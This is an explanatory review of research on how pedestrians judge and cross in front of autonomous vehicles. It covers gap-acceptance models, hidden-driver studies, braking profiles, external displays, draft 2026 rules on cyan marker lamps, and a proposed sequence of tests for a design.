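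The surveys are also weak evidence about who will use AVs. Respondents were considering a hypothetical purchase just after reading scenarios in which they died. A robotaxi app shows passengers a fare and a waiting time, without raising the question of whom the car should save in a crash. The findings could matter more if a real crash involving that choice made the news, or if a company advertised that its cars put passengers first.

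Everyday conflicts are easier to study, and researchers can put a price on them. Suryana and colleagues asked 18 AV experts about a passenger who is due at an important meeting but stuck behind a cyclist, on a road where double yellow lines forbid overtaking. The experts put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule. They were judging someone else's delay, so researchers should put similar trade-offs to passengers. A choice card could offer a 12-minute ride that stops for everyone waiting to cross and a 10-minute ride that stops only where the law requires it. Adding fares would show how much passengers would pay to save the two minutes, though some would choose the more generous ride only because the choice is hypothetical. If an operator offered both rides in its app, it could see which one people book when they are late.

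## Measuring how pedestrians respond

Pedestrians waiting to cross didn't choose to deal with an AV, and they have only a few seconds to decide whether to step out. Researchers learn little about that decision by asking about riding, fares and comfort, so they need to measure what people do at the kerb.

With an AV, pedestrians also have no driver's face to look at. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) describe the usual exchange, in which the pedestrian and the driver look at each other, the driver shows whether he will give way, and one of them goes first. In an experiment they cite, drivers stopped more often for pedestrians who stared at them. Staring at an AV has no such effect. But people already cross at night without being able to see the driver, so they may need eye contact less than they think.

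### What to record at the kerb

Gap acceptance is whether a pedestrian crosses in a given time gap before the next vehicle arrives. The critical gap is the shortest one a person would try to cross in, and it depends on the vehicle's speed as well as the person. *Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Tian and colleagues in which 60 people accepted shorter gaps when vehicles approached faster. A car four seconds away is 44 metres away at 40 km/h and 62 metres away at 56 km/h, so the faster car looks smaller and less urgent. Comparing the gaps people accept in front of AVs and ordinary cars is therefore fair only if both approach at the same speed.

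Crossing initiation time is how long someone takes to step out once a gap opens or the car starts to give way. A long delay may mean that the car's behaviour was confusing, or that the person was looking at a phone, as some pedestrians were in Rothenbücher and colleagues' study. People who give up and walk away have no initiation time. If a confusing car makes the most nervous people give up, the average for everyone else may fall, and the car's behaviour will seem clearer than it is.

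Time to collision can be calculated for a car and a pedestrian as well as for two cars. For someone in the path of a car 20 metres away at 40 km/h, it is 1.8 seconds. Time to collision helps to identify close calls, but it ignores braking. If a car brakes steadily at 3 m/s² and stops two metres short of a pedestrian, its time to collision still falls to about 1.2 seconds, although nobody was in danger. A useful additional measure is the safety margin, the time between the pedestrian leaving the car's path and the car getting there. But a margin can be comfortably large only because the pedestrian ran to escape the car.

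Receptivity questionnaires ask people how willing they are to share the road with AVs. Deb and colleagues published one with 16 statements and tested it on 482 Americans. Such questionnaires can reach people who would avoid AVs on the street, but respondents are judging an imaginary car and have plenty of time to think. People's actions can also contradict their feelings. Ye and colleagues describe a virtual-reality experiment by Woodman and colleagues in which 28 people felt less safe in a space shared with vehicles than on a road with a pavement, yet accepted shorter gaps in the shared space.

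### A model of the gap people accept

To estimate how crossing depends on the gap, researchers can show people gaps of different lengths and record whether they cross. They then fit a logit model, as they do for choices between fares:

P(cross) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*b*₀ + *b*₁ × gap)))

Here *b*₁ is how sharply people respond to each extra second of gap, and *b*₀ is how ready they are to cross in general. Suppose *b*₀ = −6 and *b*₁ = 1.5 per second. Half of people cross when *b*₀ + *b*₁ × gap = 0, which is a gap of 6/1.5, or 4.0 seconds. If a change to the car raises *b*₀ to −5.25, half of people cross at a gap of 3.5 seconds.

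| Gap | Cross when *b*₀ = −6 | Cross when *b*₀ = −5.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds | 16% | 29% |
| 3.5 seconds | 32% | 50% |
| 4.0 seconds | 50% | 68% |
| 5.0 seconds | 82% | 90% |

Pedestrians are leaving themselves less time to cross, which a company might present as growing public confidence. Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second needs 2.9 seconds to cross a 3.5-metre lane. At the gap that half of pedestrians would accept, the time to spare has fallen from 1.1 seconds to 0.6. The share who would step into a gap with no time to spare has risen from 16% to 29%.

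Pedestrians also take time to set off. In *Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles*, Rodríguez Palmeiro (2017) uses a formula from an American traffic manual that adds a start-up allowance, set at 1.9 seconds for young adults. With this allowance, crossing the lane requires a gap of 4.8 seconds, so both halfway points are too short. Someone who walks at 0.9 metres per second needs 3.9 seconds for the walking alone. Slower walkers may not allow for the extra time. In a video experiment by Liu and Tung, which Ye and colleagues describe, older people made the same crossing decisions as younger ones without realising that their slower walking left them less time.

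A shorter accepted gap is an improvement if the car is yielding, because the gap will grow and the pedestrian has no reason to wait. It is dangerous if the car has not detected the pedestrian or is not going to stop. Researchers should therefore estimate *b*₀ separately for cars that yield and cars that don't. If it rises only for cars that yield, people have become better at telling whether a car will yield. If it rises for both, they have become more willing to cross whether or not the car will yield. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), for example, an external display raised the share of the 153 participants who said they would cross immediately from 0.65% to 8.5%, which is an improvement only if the car was going to stop.

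Testing the same people with ordinary cars afterwards would also be useful, because someone who gets used to stepping out in front of robotaxis may do the same in front of a human driver who is looking at a phone.

### A driver disguised as a seat

In 2015, Rothenbücher and colleagues disguised a driver as a car seat to make a car look driverless. He looked out through thin black fabric and steered with the bottom of the wheel. The car had fake sensors on the roof and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car". The team filmed 67 people who encountered it on the Stanford campus, 49 at a crosswalk and 18 at a traffic circle, where the researchers mainly watched cyclists.

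Of the 30 people interviewed afterwards, 24 had noticed that no driver was visible and 26 thought the car was driving itself. Most people in the videos seemed to cross normally. On the second day the driver approached faster, stopped later and briefly moved off again just as people were about to cross. Some people then hesitated or looked for a driver, and two walked around the car to avoid passing in front of it. No one else among the 67 clearly avoided it.

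This suggests that the car's movements bothered people more than the empty seat did, but the evidence is weak. Rothenbücher and colleagues did not film anyone encountering an ordinary car, so seven researchers who watched the videos together had to judge what counted as behaving "normally". Pedestrians at the crosswalk had the right of way over cars leaving the car park, so most would have expected to go first whoever was driving. With 2 people in 67 avoiding the car, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%. The interviews can't show whether people noticed the missing driver before they decided to cross or halfway across.

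Later researchers used the same disguise elsewhere. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020) reports a field study of 130 people in the Netherlands, who did change their behaviour when the car seemed driverless. Compared with people on their own, groups looked at the seemingly driverless car for longer and at a normal car for less time. Longer looks could be a sign of caution or of curiosity, since some of the Stanford pedestrians stopped to take photos. In *I, AV*, Large, Hallewell and colleagues used a hidden driver to study a larger sample of 520 pedestrians.

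### The Delft experiments

Rodríguez Palmeiro tested 24 students at Delft University of Technology on a closed road. In most of the trials, someone sat behind the wheel while a passenger secretly drove with a joystick. The participants stood on the pavement, stepped forward at the first moment they would cross, and stepped back at the last moment they thought crossing was safe. Their critical gap was the time the car took to reach them after they stepped back.

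| What participants saw | How the car was driven | Average critical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver | Steering wheel | 5.74 seconds |
| Attentive driver | Joystick | 6.17 seconds |
| Driver reading a newspaper | Joystick | 6.13 seconds |
| Inattentive driver, "self-driving" signs on bonnet and door | Joystick | 6.14 seconds |
| Inattentive driver, "self-driving" sign on roof | Joystick | 6.44 seconds |

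Rodríguez Palmeiro tested the gaps in metres and found no significant difference between any of the cars. Measured in seconds, people left about half a second more for a car that seemed to drive itself, but the car went more slowly with the joystick, and a slower car takes longer to cover the same distance. The fair comparison is therefore with the attentive driver in the joystick car, for whom people left 6.17 seconds. Only the roof sign produced a longer gap, by 0.27 seconds, while individual participants typically differed from the average by about two seconds.

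With so few people, the experiment would probably have missed a real difference of half a second. The average may also hide opposite reactions. Among participants who said the signs had influenced them, seven felt less safe or less certain, but three felt safer because they assumed the car would always stop. Those three are the most likely to get hurt, but the average would hardly change if other people's caution offset their risk-taking. Researchers should report the shortest gaps as well as the average.

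The participants also knew that they would never have to cross, and rated the experiment's realism at 6.4 out of 10. It is also unclear how many of them the joystick fooled. The thesis reports that most participants thought the car drove itself at least some of the time, but *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, the version published by Rodríguez Palmeiro, van der Kint and colleagues, puts the share at about half. Participants who weren't fooled would have seen the man with the newspaper as a very bad driver.

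Nuñez Velasco and colleagues ran another experiment in Delft, with 55 participants in virtual reality. According to Ye and colleagues, people who recognised the vehicle as automated trusted it more but were less willing to cross in front of it.

### Whether it matters that nobody is driving

Ye and colleagues also describe Zhao and colleagues' online survey of 493 people in Australia. Respondents expressed more trust, saw less risk and had more positive attitudes when they considered crossing in front of an AV than in front of a human driver. The studies appear to disagree about whether pedestrians respond more favourably to AVs or to human drivers.

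| Study | Method | People | What it measured | Effect of a car that seemed automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rothenbücher and colleagues | Hidden driver, campus | 67 | Walking path and hesitation | Little, but no ordinary car for comparison |
| *On-Road and Online Studies* | Hidden driver, Netherlands | 130 | Behaviour, including looking | Behaviour changed |
| Rodríguez Palmeiro | Joystick car, closed road | 24 | Critical gap | No significant difference |
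| Nuñez Velasco and colleagues | Virtual reality | 55 | Intention to cross | Less willing |
| Zhao and colleagues | Online survey | 493 | Trust, perceived risk and attitude | More favourable |

Some of the conflict between findings comes from measuring different things. A pedestrian can stare at an empty driver's seat and still cross as she otherwise would. The virtual-reality experiment and the survey agree that people trust AVs more, but they seem to disagree about whether people act on that trust, which a survey can't show. A survey respondent may imagine an AV that always works, while a pedestrian at the kerb has to wonder whether the approaching one has detected her.

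The situations also differed. Pedestrians had priority at the Stanford crosswalk, but the Delft road had no marked crossing. Rodríguez Palmeiro's participants said they relied mainly on the car's speed and distance, which were much the same regardless of the signs. The most likely explanation is that an empty seat has only a small average effect on crossing when the car moves predictably, and a larger one when its movements are ambiguous and people start looking for a driver. However, all five studies date from 2022 or earlier, when few people had encountered a real driverless car. People who pass robotaxis every day may have learned to expect them to stop.

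### Trust and perceived risk

*Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues, 2019) examines how driving style and traffic signals affect trust. Thirty people, 28 of them students, wore virtual-reality headsets and walked on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. They carried numbered balls across a two-lane street, a task that disguised the researchers' interest in how they crossed. Driverless cars approached at 56 km/h. Defensive cars reacted to a pedestrian from 50 metres away, normal ones from 30 metres and aggressive ones from 10 metres. Each participant experienced all three styles with and without a traffic signal.

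People trusted the cars less when they thought the driving was aggressive, and more when there was a traffic light. The light also weakened the effect of aggressive driving, presumably because people expected the cars to stop at a red light even if they drove aggressively. The questionnaire's scores for trust in the car may therefore partly reflect trust in the traffic light.

In the conditions where average trust was higher, people stepped out closer to the cars and spent more time crossing when or where they weren't supposed to. They also waited longer, which Jayaraman and colleagues had not expected and suggest was because people who trusted the cars felt less hurried. A simpler explanation is that trust was higher where there was a signal, and people there had to wait for it to change. Either way, a long wait is a poor sign of distrust. Gaze may be a better measure, because people who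 trusted the cars more tended to look at them less while crossing, although the correlations were weak (−0.34 for normal driving and −0.25 for aggressive driving).

Ye and colleagues tested whether trust affects the gap people accept. They showed 603 people in China a virtual-reality video of nine automated trucks passing at 20 km/h on a single-lane road. The gaps between trucks grew from 2 to 9 seconds, and participants pressed a button to show when they would cross. The average accepted gap was 5.35 seconds, and about 10% of people accepted a gap of 3 seconds or less.

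Trust affected the gap people accepted mainly through perceived risk, and its direct effect was almost zero (path coefficient −0.02). People who trusted automated trucks more saw less risk in crossing (−0.17), and people who saw more risk waited for longer gaps (0.49). Multiplying these two coefficients gives an indirect effect of −0.08. Accepted gaps had a standard deviation of 1.43 seconds, so someone whose trust was one standard deviation higher would accept a gap only about 0.12 seconds shorter. The same increase in perceived risk would lengthen the gap by about 0.7 seconds. Habits also mattered more than trust. People who reported being considerate to other road users waited for longer gaps, while those who often broke traffic rules accepted shorter ones.

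The order of the questions and the gaps makes the role of perceived risk less certain. Participants answered the questions about risk after choosing a gap, so someone who had just accepted a short one may have played down the danger to justify it. The gaps also always grew, so anyone who wanted a longer one had to wait, and participants could have pressed the button early either because they were impatient or because they saw little risk. Showing the gaps in random order and asking at least half the participants about risk first would help to separate these explanations.

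Ye and colleagues' figure of 5.35 seconds may also include the time each truck took to pass. They describe the spacing as headways, which traffic engineers usually measure from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next. Each truck was 9.5 metres long and took 1.7 seconds to pass, so if the researchers used the usual definition, the average person had only about 3.6 seconds of empty road. The experiment also had no trucks with human drivers for comparison, so it can't show whether automation made people more or less cautious.

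*Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bedekar, 2025) analysed a survey of pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, where companies had been testing AVs. The paper dates the survey to 2021 and reports more than 1,200 respondents, although its tables of safety ratings cover only 787. These respondents rated the safety of AVs at about 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who were extremely familiar with the technology gave an average rating of 4.0, compared with 2.8 among those who were not familiar at all. Ratings varied less by age, from 4.1 among people aged 18 to 24 to 3.5 among those aged 55 to 64.

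Familiarity may make people feel safer, but people who already like AVs are also more likely to read about them. Bedekar's statistical model typically mispredicted an individual's rating by about 1.1 points, a large error on a five-point scale. The ratings also don't measure how people cross the road. A cyclist who gives AVs 4 out of 5 may be thinking of how much room the cars leave when overtaking, which has little to do with crossing on foot.

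### From the headset to the street

Jayaraman and colleagues cite a study by Deb and colleagues in which pedestrians reacted to virtual traffic much as they do to real traffic. This is good reason to trust comparisons made within one experiment, such as the finding that signals reduce the harm done by aggressive driving. It is weaker evidence that people would accept the same gaps in traffic on a street, where a mistake could kill them, as they do in a headset.

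Virtual cars can also brake harder than real ones. Jayaraman and colleagues' aggressive cars were designed to react 10 metres from a pedestrian and stop one metre short. From 56 km/h, that requires braking at about 13.5 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres allow. Participants who stepped out and were not hit may have learned to trust braking that an ordinary car could not match. Researchers should check that the braking is possible before drawing conclusions about trust.

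*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) describes an experiment with a real vehicle that drove itself. Volunteers were told that it would change speed, either to let them pass or to try to pass in front of them. An experimenter on board held down a control to keep the vehicle running. If a crossing became unsafe, the experimenter aborted it and the pedestrian counted as "dead". The setup needs no headset or disguised driver, and people have to judge a vehicle that responds to them. But they started walking after a countdown and knew that someone was ready to stop the vehicle, unlike pedestrians who meet a robotaxi on the street.

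In cities with robotaxis, researchers can film people crossing in front of robotaxis and ordinary cars at the same place. They should compare encounters in which the vehicles approached at similar speeds and distances. Otherwise, a difference in how people cross could come from how robotaxis drive rather than from the empty driver's seat. The sample would need to be much larger than in the hidden-driver study at Stanford. If 10% of people hesitate in front of ordinary cars and 15% in front of robotaxis, researchers would need about 690 crossings in front of each type of vehicle for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if many people crossed in groups, because people in a group tend to move together.

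Filming would also capture pedestrians whom crash records miss, such as those who step back onto the kerb or wait for a car that is already waiting for them. Someone who takes another route to avoid robotaxis won't appear in the film, so researchers should also interview people who live nearby.

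## Designing how the car drives and signals around pedestrians

A pedestrian may not realise that a car is waiting for her to cross, so she waits too. Designers can make this clearer through how the car brakes, where it stops, and what lights or messages it displays. They should start with the braking, because pedestrians judge mainly by how a car moves.

### Braking that pedestrians can read

In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), people encountered automated vehicles with five different exteriors. They rated the vehicle's yielding, speed and distance as more important to their crossing decisions than any feature of its appearance. Their behaviour matched these ratings. Whether they crossed in front of or behind the vehicle depended mostly on whether it yielded, and the exterior made little difference.

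*A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) reports that early braking showed pedestrians that a car was giving way and made them comfortable, while late, abrupt braking seemed aggressive and reduced their trust. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) reports that harsh braking also led pedestrians to take avoiding action.

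A car can start braking too early for pedestrians to notice. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) describes evidence that people judge a distant car by the gap in front of it, whether or not it is yielding. Braking mainly influences people who decide late, when the car is close and a low speed suggests it will stop.

The table compares three ways of stopping from 40 km/h. Time lost is relative to covering the same distance without slowing. The last column shows how hard a driver 10 metres behind, who takes 1.5 seconds to react, must brake to avoid a collision.

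| Braking, m/s² | Distance | Time to stop | Speed lost in first second | Time lost | Braking needed behind, m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 69 m | 12.3 s | 3 km/h | 6.2 s | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 31 m | 5.6 s | 7 km/h | 2.8 s | 2.6 |
| 3.5 | 18 m | 3.2 s | 13 km/h | 1.6 s | 5.6 |

The gentlest braking is safest for a pedestrian who steps out as soon as the car starts braking. Even if the car then stopped braking and carried on at 40 km/h, it would take 6.2 seconds to reach her, long enough for her to set off and cross one lane. If the two cars that brake harder did the same, they would reach her in 2.8 and 1.6 seconds, so she would depend entirely on the car continuing to brake.

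A cautious pedestrian who waits for the car to stop would wait less time if it braked harder. If all three cars are 69 metres away and brake as late as they can, the one that brakes most gently takes 12 seconds to stop. The others take about 9 and 8 seconds because they cover more of the distance at full speed. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, 41% of respondents said they would wait for a car without a display to stop before crossing in front of it.

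Braking at 0.9 m/s² gives passengers the smoothest ride but loses them the most time. Braking at 2 m/s² is close to the hardest that city drivers normally use, and 3.5 m/s² would feel rough. Drivers following a gently braking car also lose time, but are in little danger from it. A driver who followed the hardest-braking car too closely and reacted slowly would need to brake at 5.6 m/s², and might not manage it.

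A reasonable compromise would be to brake noticeably and then ease off. A car that brakes at 2 m/s² for 1.5 seconds and then at 1.2 m/s² slows by 11 km/h in the first stage and stops in 42 metres and about 8 seconds. Pedestrians should see this more easily than steady braking at 0.9 m/s², though designers would need to test it. They can reserve braking at 3.5 m/s² and above for when people step out unexpectedly.

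Stopping well short of the pedestrian also helps. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* cites work by Domeyer and colleagues in which exaggerated braking and stopping short made people more confident about crossing. Stopping short adds little discomfort for passengers, since a car that starts braking 31 metres away must decelerate at 2.4 m/s² instead of 2.0 to stop five metres short. The extra space also makes the pedestrian easier to see from the next lane.

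Moving sideways is a less reliable signal, because a car that steers away from the kerb could be giving a pedestrian more room or preparing to drive around her. The virtual-reality review found that unusual paths could create mistrust, so a car that intends to yield should probably slow down without steering to the side.

### What a display can show

An external display is a light, text, symbol or sound on the outside of an AV. Researchers often call it an eHMI, for external human–machine interface. It can convey four kinds of message:

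- the car is driving itself
- what the car is doing now, such as "Braking"
- what the car intends to do, such as stop
- what the pedestrian should do, such as "Walk"

Light signals are visible from many angles and need no translation, but people have to learn what they mean. Text is more explicit, but it only works for people who can read the language. Familiar symbols partly avoid that problem. Sound can reach people who can't see the car, but on a busy street they may not know which car it came from.

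Pedestrians tend to like advice from a car about whether to cross. In *Vehicle-To-Pedestrian Communication Feedback Module*, Schmidt-Wolf and Feil-Seifer (2022) asked 63 people to rank text, symbols, lights and projections on the road. Symbols came first for clarity, trust, acceptance and preference. The best-rated text was "Safe to cross", and a walking figure like the one on a traffic light was among the best-rated symbols.

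It is risky for a car to display "Safe to cross" because the car controls only its own movement. It can stop without having detected a motorcyclist coming up on its other side. "Stopping" would still be true, and it leaves the pedestrian to check the rest of the road.

### Evidence that displays help

In the 2025 survey that found people more willing to cross in front of a car with a display, about 80% said they would feel safer if the car had one, but 15% said they would feel less safe. Respondents read descriptions of a car and always considered the version without a display first, so some may have guessed that the second version was supposed to be better. Many also found the design cluttered. It combined text, a speedometer, a walking figure, a label and a loudspeaker.

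*eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler design on 40 people in virtual reality. Each person took the roles of pedestrian, driver and cyclist. In half the trials, a cyan light band around the AV pulsed slowly when the car was yielding. Nobody told participants what the light meant. With the band, average trust rose from 2.97 to 3.72 out of 5, and perceived safety rose from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from −3 to +3. The car yielded either way, so the improvement came from the light.

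Behaviour changed less consistently. Pedestrians took about as long to step into the road with the band as without it. Drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner, but cyclists entered 1.4 seconds later, even though they had the right of way. Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can work for all three groups. The groups' ratings support this, but the cyclists' delay is a reason to test each group separately on the road.

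A display might also work better if it lit up only when people needed it. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, built one that estimates how inclined the car and the pedestrian each are to go first. If *c* and *p* are these estimates, from 0 (will wait) to 1 (will go), their agreement is:

agreement = *c*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *c*)

If the car scores 0.05 and the pedestrian 0.97, agreement is 0.92, which is above the threshold of 0.9, so the display stays dark. If both hesitate, with scores of 0.2 and 0.3, agreement is 0.38 and the display lights up. The system learned to estimate these scores from 275 encounters that drones filmed at junctions without traffic lights.

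Thirty-two people tried it in virtual reality. When the car yielded, the encounter took an average of 10.1 seconds with no display, 8.8 with a "WALK" sign that lit up whenever the car came within 25 metres, and 7.6 with the selective display. People also reported paying more attention to other traffic with the selective display than with the "WALK" sign.

The selective display lit up in every one of these yielding trials, so its advantage must have come from when it lit up rather than from staying dark. The fixed display showed "WALK" too early, at 25 metres. The car didn't start braking until 15 metres, so for 1.4 seconds pedestrians saw "WALK" while the car was still moving at full speed. When the car didn't yield, the selective display showed "DON'T WALK" in only 17 of 32 trials. In the other 15 it stayed dark because the system predicted that the pedestrian would wait anyway.

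When a selective display is off, a pedestrian on a real street can't tell whether the car has classed a message as unnecessary, hasn't detected her, or has a broken lamp.

### Where displays go wrong

Most experiments involve one pedestrian and one car. But in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people cross two lanes of AVs travelling at 14.4 km/h in virtual reality. The cars in each lane either had no display or showed a description of their own behaviour ("Braking" or "Driving") or advice ("Walk" or "Stop"). An eye tracker recorded where people looked.

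| Displays | Average wait before crossing |
|---|---|
| Neither lane | 11.7 seconds |
| One lane only | 7.6 to 9.5 seconds |
| Both lanes | 13.4 to 15.0 seconds |

A display in one lane therefore saved pedestrians time, but displays in both lanes slowed them down. A street where every car had a display could take longer to cross than a street where none did.

Displays on cars in one lane also affected how people responded to cars in the other. Ye and colleagues counted someone as misled if they spent unusually little time both looking at the cars that weren't yielding and waiting for them, compared with people who saw no such display. "Walk" on cars in the far lane misled 53% of people when the near cars had no display and kept going, while "Braking" misled 11%. When the near cars showed "Stop", "Walk" in the far lane still misled 47%.

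Displays that describe what the car is doing don't always work better than displays that advise pedestrians. When both lanes had displays but only the near lane yielded, "Braking" in the near lane misled 29% to 31% of people, while "Walk" misled only 4%. Participants also rated advice as more useful and satisfying. However, advice led to the largest errors, which happened before people stepped in front of the nearest cars.

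A clear sign could make people look and wait less simply because they understood it. People misled in this sense by far-lane signs weren't necessarily hit, but they had about five times the odds of clearing the near lane less than 1.5 seconds before the next car arrived. The average safety margin in that lane was 2.6 seconds without displays. It was shorter with every combination of displays, and only 1.2 seconds with the worst.

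The participants were all aged 20 to 28, and 35 of the 45 worked in or studied transport. Less expert pedestrians might make different mistakes.

### Overtrust, and several people reading one message

A pedestrian overtrusts a display if she relies on it when she should be checking the car or the rest of the road. Suppose a fault makes a car display "Stopping" when it isn't stopping. If 2 in 100 pedestrians would normally step out before seeing a car brake, and the display raises this to 30 in 100, then 15 times as many people are in the road when the car fails to stop. If the display had worked perfectly for months beforehand, pedestrians would trust it more.

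The experiments by Colley, Sun, Ye and their colleagues can't show how often this would happen, because none of their displays gave false information about the car's own behaviour, but Ye and colleagues cite studies in which overly prescriptive messages prompted people to cross too early. A car should therefore display a yielding message only once it is braking and has confirmed that it can stop. It should keep the message on until people are clear of its path, then turn it off and pause before moving.

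A truthful message can still mislead a pedestrian it wasn't meant for. If a car shows "Walk" to a woman at a crossing, a man 15 metres further along may see it too. The car might let her cross and then accelerate towards him. A message such as "Stopping" is less likely to invite him into the road, but he still can't tell where the car will stop. Braking gives him better information, because he can see the car stop before it reaches him.

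Part of the case for signalling to pedestrians through motion alone is that everyone who can see the car can see it slow down, nobody has to learn a code, and the signal is hard to separate from what the car is doing. The virtual-reality review found that people still based their decisions on the car's movement even though they said they wanted displays.

A car's motion is ambiguous at low speed. As Colley and colleagues point out, a car that starts to slow may be yielding, approaching cautiously or unsure what to do. A stationary car may be about to move. A display is most useful here, to confirm that the car will stay where it is. Designers should get the braking right first, then add a simple display only if it helps in these situations without leading people to step in front of cars that aren't yielding.

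### Rules on lamps in 2026

On 23 October 2026 the US regulator, NHTSA, proposed letting automated vehicles show cyan lamps when nobody inside is expected to watch the road. Manufacturers that chose to fit them would need four to eight steady lamps, mounted at least 15 inches above the ground (EconoTimes, *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps*, 2026). A driverless car without the lamps would still be legal (Potter, *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*). NHTSA planned to take comments for 30 days after formally publishing the proposal.

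A United Nations task force is drafting an international regulation on similar lamps. A June 2026 version made front and rear lamps mandatory and prohibited manual switching, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs. By September, GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a draft from an international group of lighting experts, set requirements only for vehicles that have the lamps. It also tentatively allowed their use to be prohibited. Japan had asked whether the lamps comply with the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic.

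Neither proposal was in force in October 2026, so manufacturers had to check what each country's existing lighting law allowed. The lamps in both proposals would show only that the car is driving itself, whereas the displays in most pedestrian experiments show whether it is yielding.

In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp* (2025), France and Japan were among those who wanted marker lamps to be visible from all sides, for pedestrians as well as police. A later proposal, UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), gives social acceptance, enforcement and the passage of emergency vehicles as reasons for having the lamps. It would prohibit flashing and allow brightness to change only to dim the lamps at night.

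Using cyan for both signals could confuse pedestrians. Colley and colleagues used a pulsing cyan band to mean "I am yielding", while the American proposal would use steady cyan to mean "nobody is driving". A pedestrian who had learned the first meaning might step in front of a car displaying the second. Cities that allow both signals would need to test them together.

### The crossing game

A car that always yields may encourage people to step in front of it. Adam Millard-Ball described this in 2018 as a game of chicken, in which the pedestrian and the car each benefit from going first but both lose if they crash. The payoffs below are invented, with losses measured in seconds and a crash counted as a loss of 10,000. The pedestrian's payoff comes first.

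| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 0, −6 | −10,000, −10,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | −8, −8 | −5, 0 |

The car does best to yield if the pedestrian crosses and to keep going if she waits. Both outcomes are stable, so which one occurs depends on what each predicts the other will do.

If the chance that the car keeps going is *q*, the pedestrian loses 10,000*q* seconds on average by crossing and 5*q* + 8(1 − *q*) seconds by waiting. Crossing is better for her when *q* is below about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. Human drivers are distracted or aggressive often enough that she will usually wait. If she is sure that an AV will stop, crossing is always better for her.

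Millard-Ball expected this to make city centres better for walking, but also to slow AVs down and make them less attractive to passengers. It would be indefensible for an operator to tackle the problem by making its cars less predictable, because to deter the pedestrian in this example, a car would have to keep going at least once in every 1,250 times someone stepped out.

Real pedestrians have other reasons to wait. They may not know whether the car has detected them, or they may be polite, law-abiding or in no hurry. Some also already take advantage of human drivers. *The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites observations of 3,460 pedestrians in Yulin, where 23% of those crossing alone and 30% of those in groups ignored a red light. In rush hour, crowds could give cars little choice but to wait. The game suggests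 that AVs would make this more common. To measure any increase, researchers would need to watch the same crossings as the number of robotaxis grew.

### Blocking, harassment and assertive driving

Some people have deliberately obstructed robotaxis. In 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In 2024, two men in the city stood in front of a Waymo car and pestered the woman inside for her phone number while the car waited. A car's caution can therefore trap its passenger, but these incidents don't show how often that happens. Operators could publish the number of deliberate blockages per thousand rides.

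More assertive driving wouldn't have helped that passenger, since the car couldn't safely push through the men. She needed a quick way to reach someone who could call the police or find the car another route. Assertiveness is more useful when a car hesitates for people who don't want to cross. In 2025, Waymo told reporters that it was making its cars more assertive, partly because hesitant cars disrupted traffic.

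A car loses about 12 seconds when it stops from 40 km/h, if it brakes at 2 m/s², waits four seconds and accelerates again at 1 m/s². If it passes ten people near the kerb and only two want to cross, stopping for the other eight would add more than a minute and a half to the trip. Slowing to 25 km/h for each of those eight would add less than ten seconds in total, and would cut the distance needed to stop at 3.5 m/s² from 18 metres to 7.

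People take a low speed as a sign of yielding, so a car that slows to 25 km/h and holds that speed could tempt someone to step out just as it drives on. The car should therefore show early whether it will yield, either by continuing to slow until it stops or by gently speeding up while there is still plenty of room. If the person moves towards the road, the car must yield.

Designers can call a car assertive if it moves off promptly once a pedestrian has stopped or waved it on. Driving towards someone to make them wait is intimidation, even if the car would brake in time. Researchers can tell the two apart by counting how often pedestrians step back or hurry. If trips get faster but pedestrians do this more often, the operator is saving its passengers time by intimidating pedestrians.

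### Testing a design

Most participants in the experiments described here were young adults. Colley and colleagues' participants were aged 21 to 30, and all had driving licences. Colley and colleagues cite research showing that children may misinterpret displays and that people with impaired vision prefer clear speech. Someone who walks at 0.9 metres per second takes almost eight seconds to cross two lanes, so a car that moves off after five seconds could frighten an older pedestrian even if they had understood its signals. A design should pass these tests in order, with children, older people and disabled people taking part from the start.

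1. Replay recorded street scenes in software. Check that the car brakes early enough, that its message always matches its movement, and that the message never comes on before the car can stop. Include faults, such as a lamp that stays lit.

2. Show people the car without explaining the display, and ask what it will do next. Include children, people who are colour-blind and people who can't read the local language. Play any sounds to blind participants and ask where the car is as well as what it is doing. Count dangerous misreadings separately from harmless ones. If none of 60 people makes a dangerous mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 5%.

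3. Compare early and late braking, each with and without the display, in virtual reality. Some cars should yield and others shouldn't, and some trials should include a second lane, a second pedestrian or a false message. The main measure should be how often people step in front of a car that isn't stopping. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 430 such trials with each design, or more if each person does several.

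4. Use a real car on a closed road, with a safety driver. Have participants raise a hand when they would cross instead of walking in front of it, since nobody should have to risk an injury to test a lamp. Blind participants should try the car with background traffic noise, because a voice that is clear in a quiet car park may be inaudible on a street.

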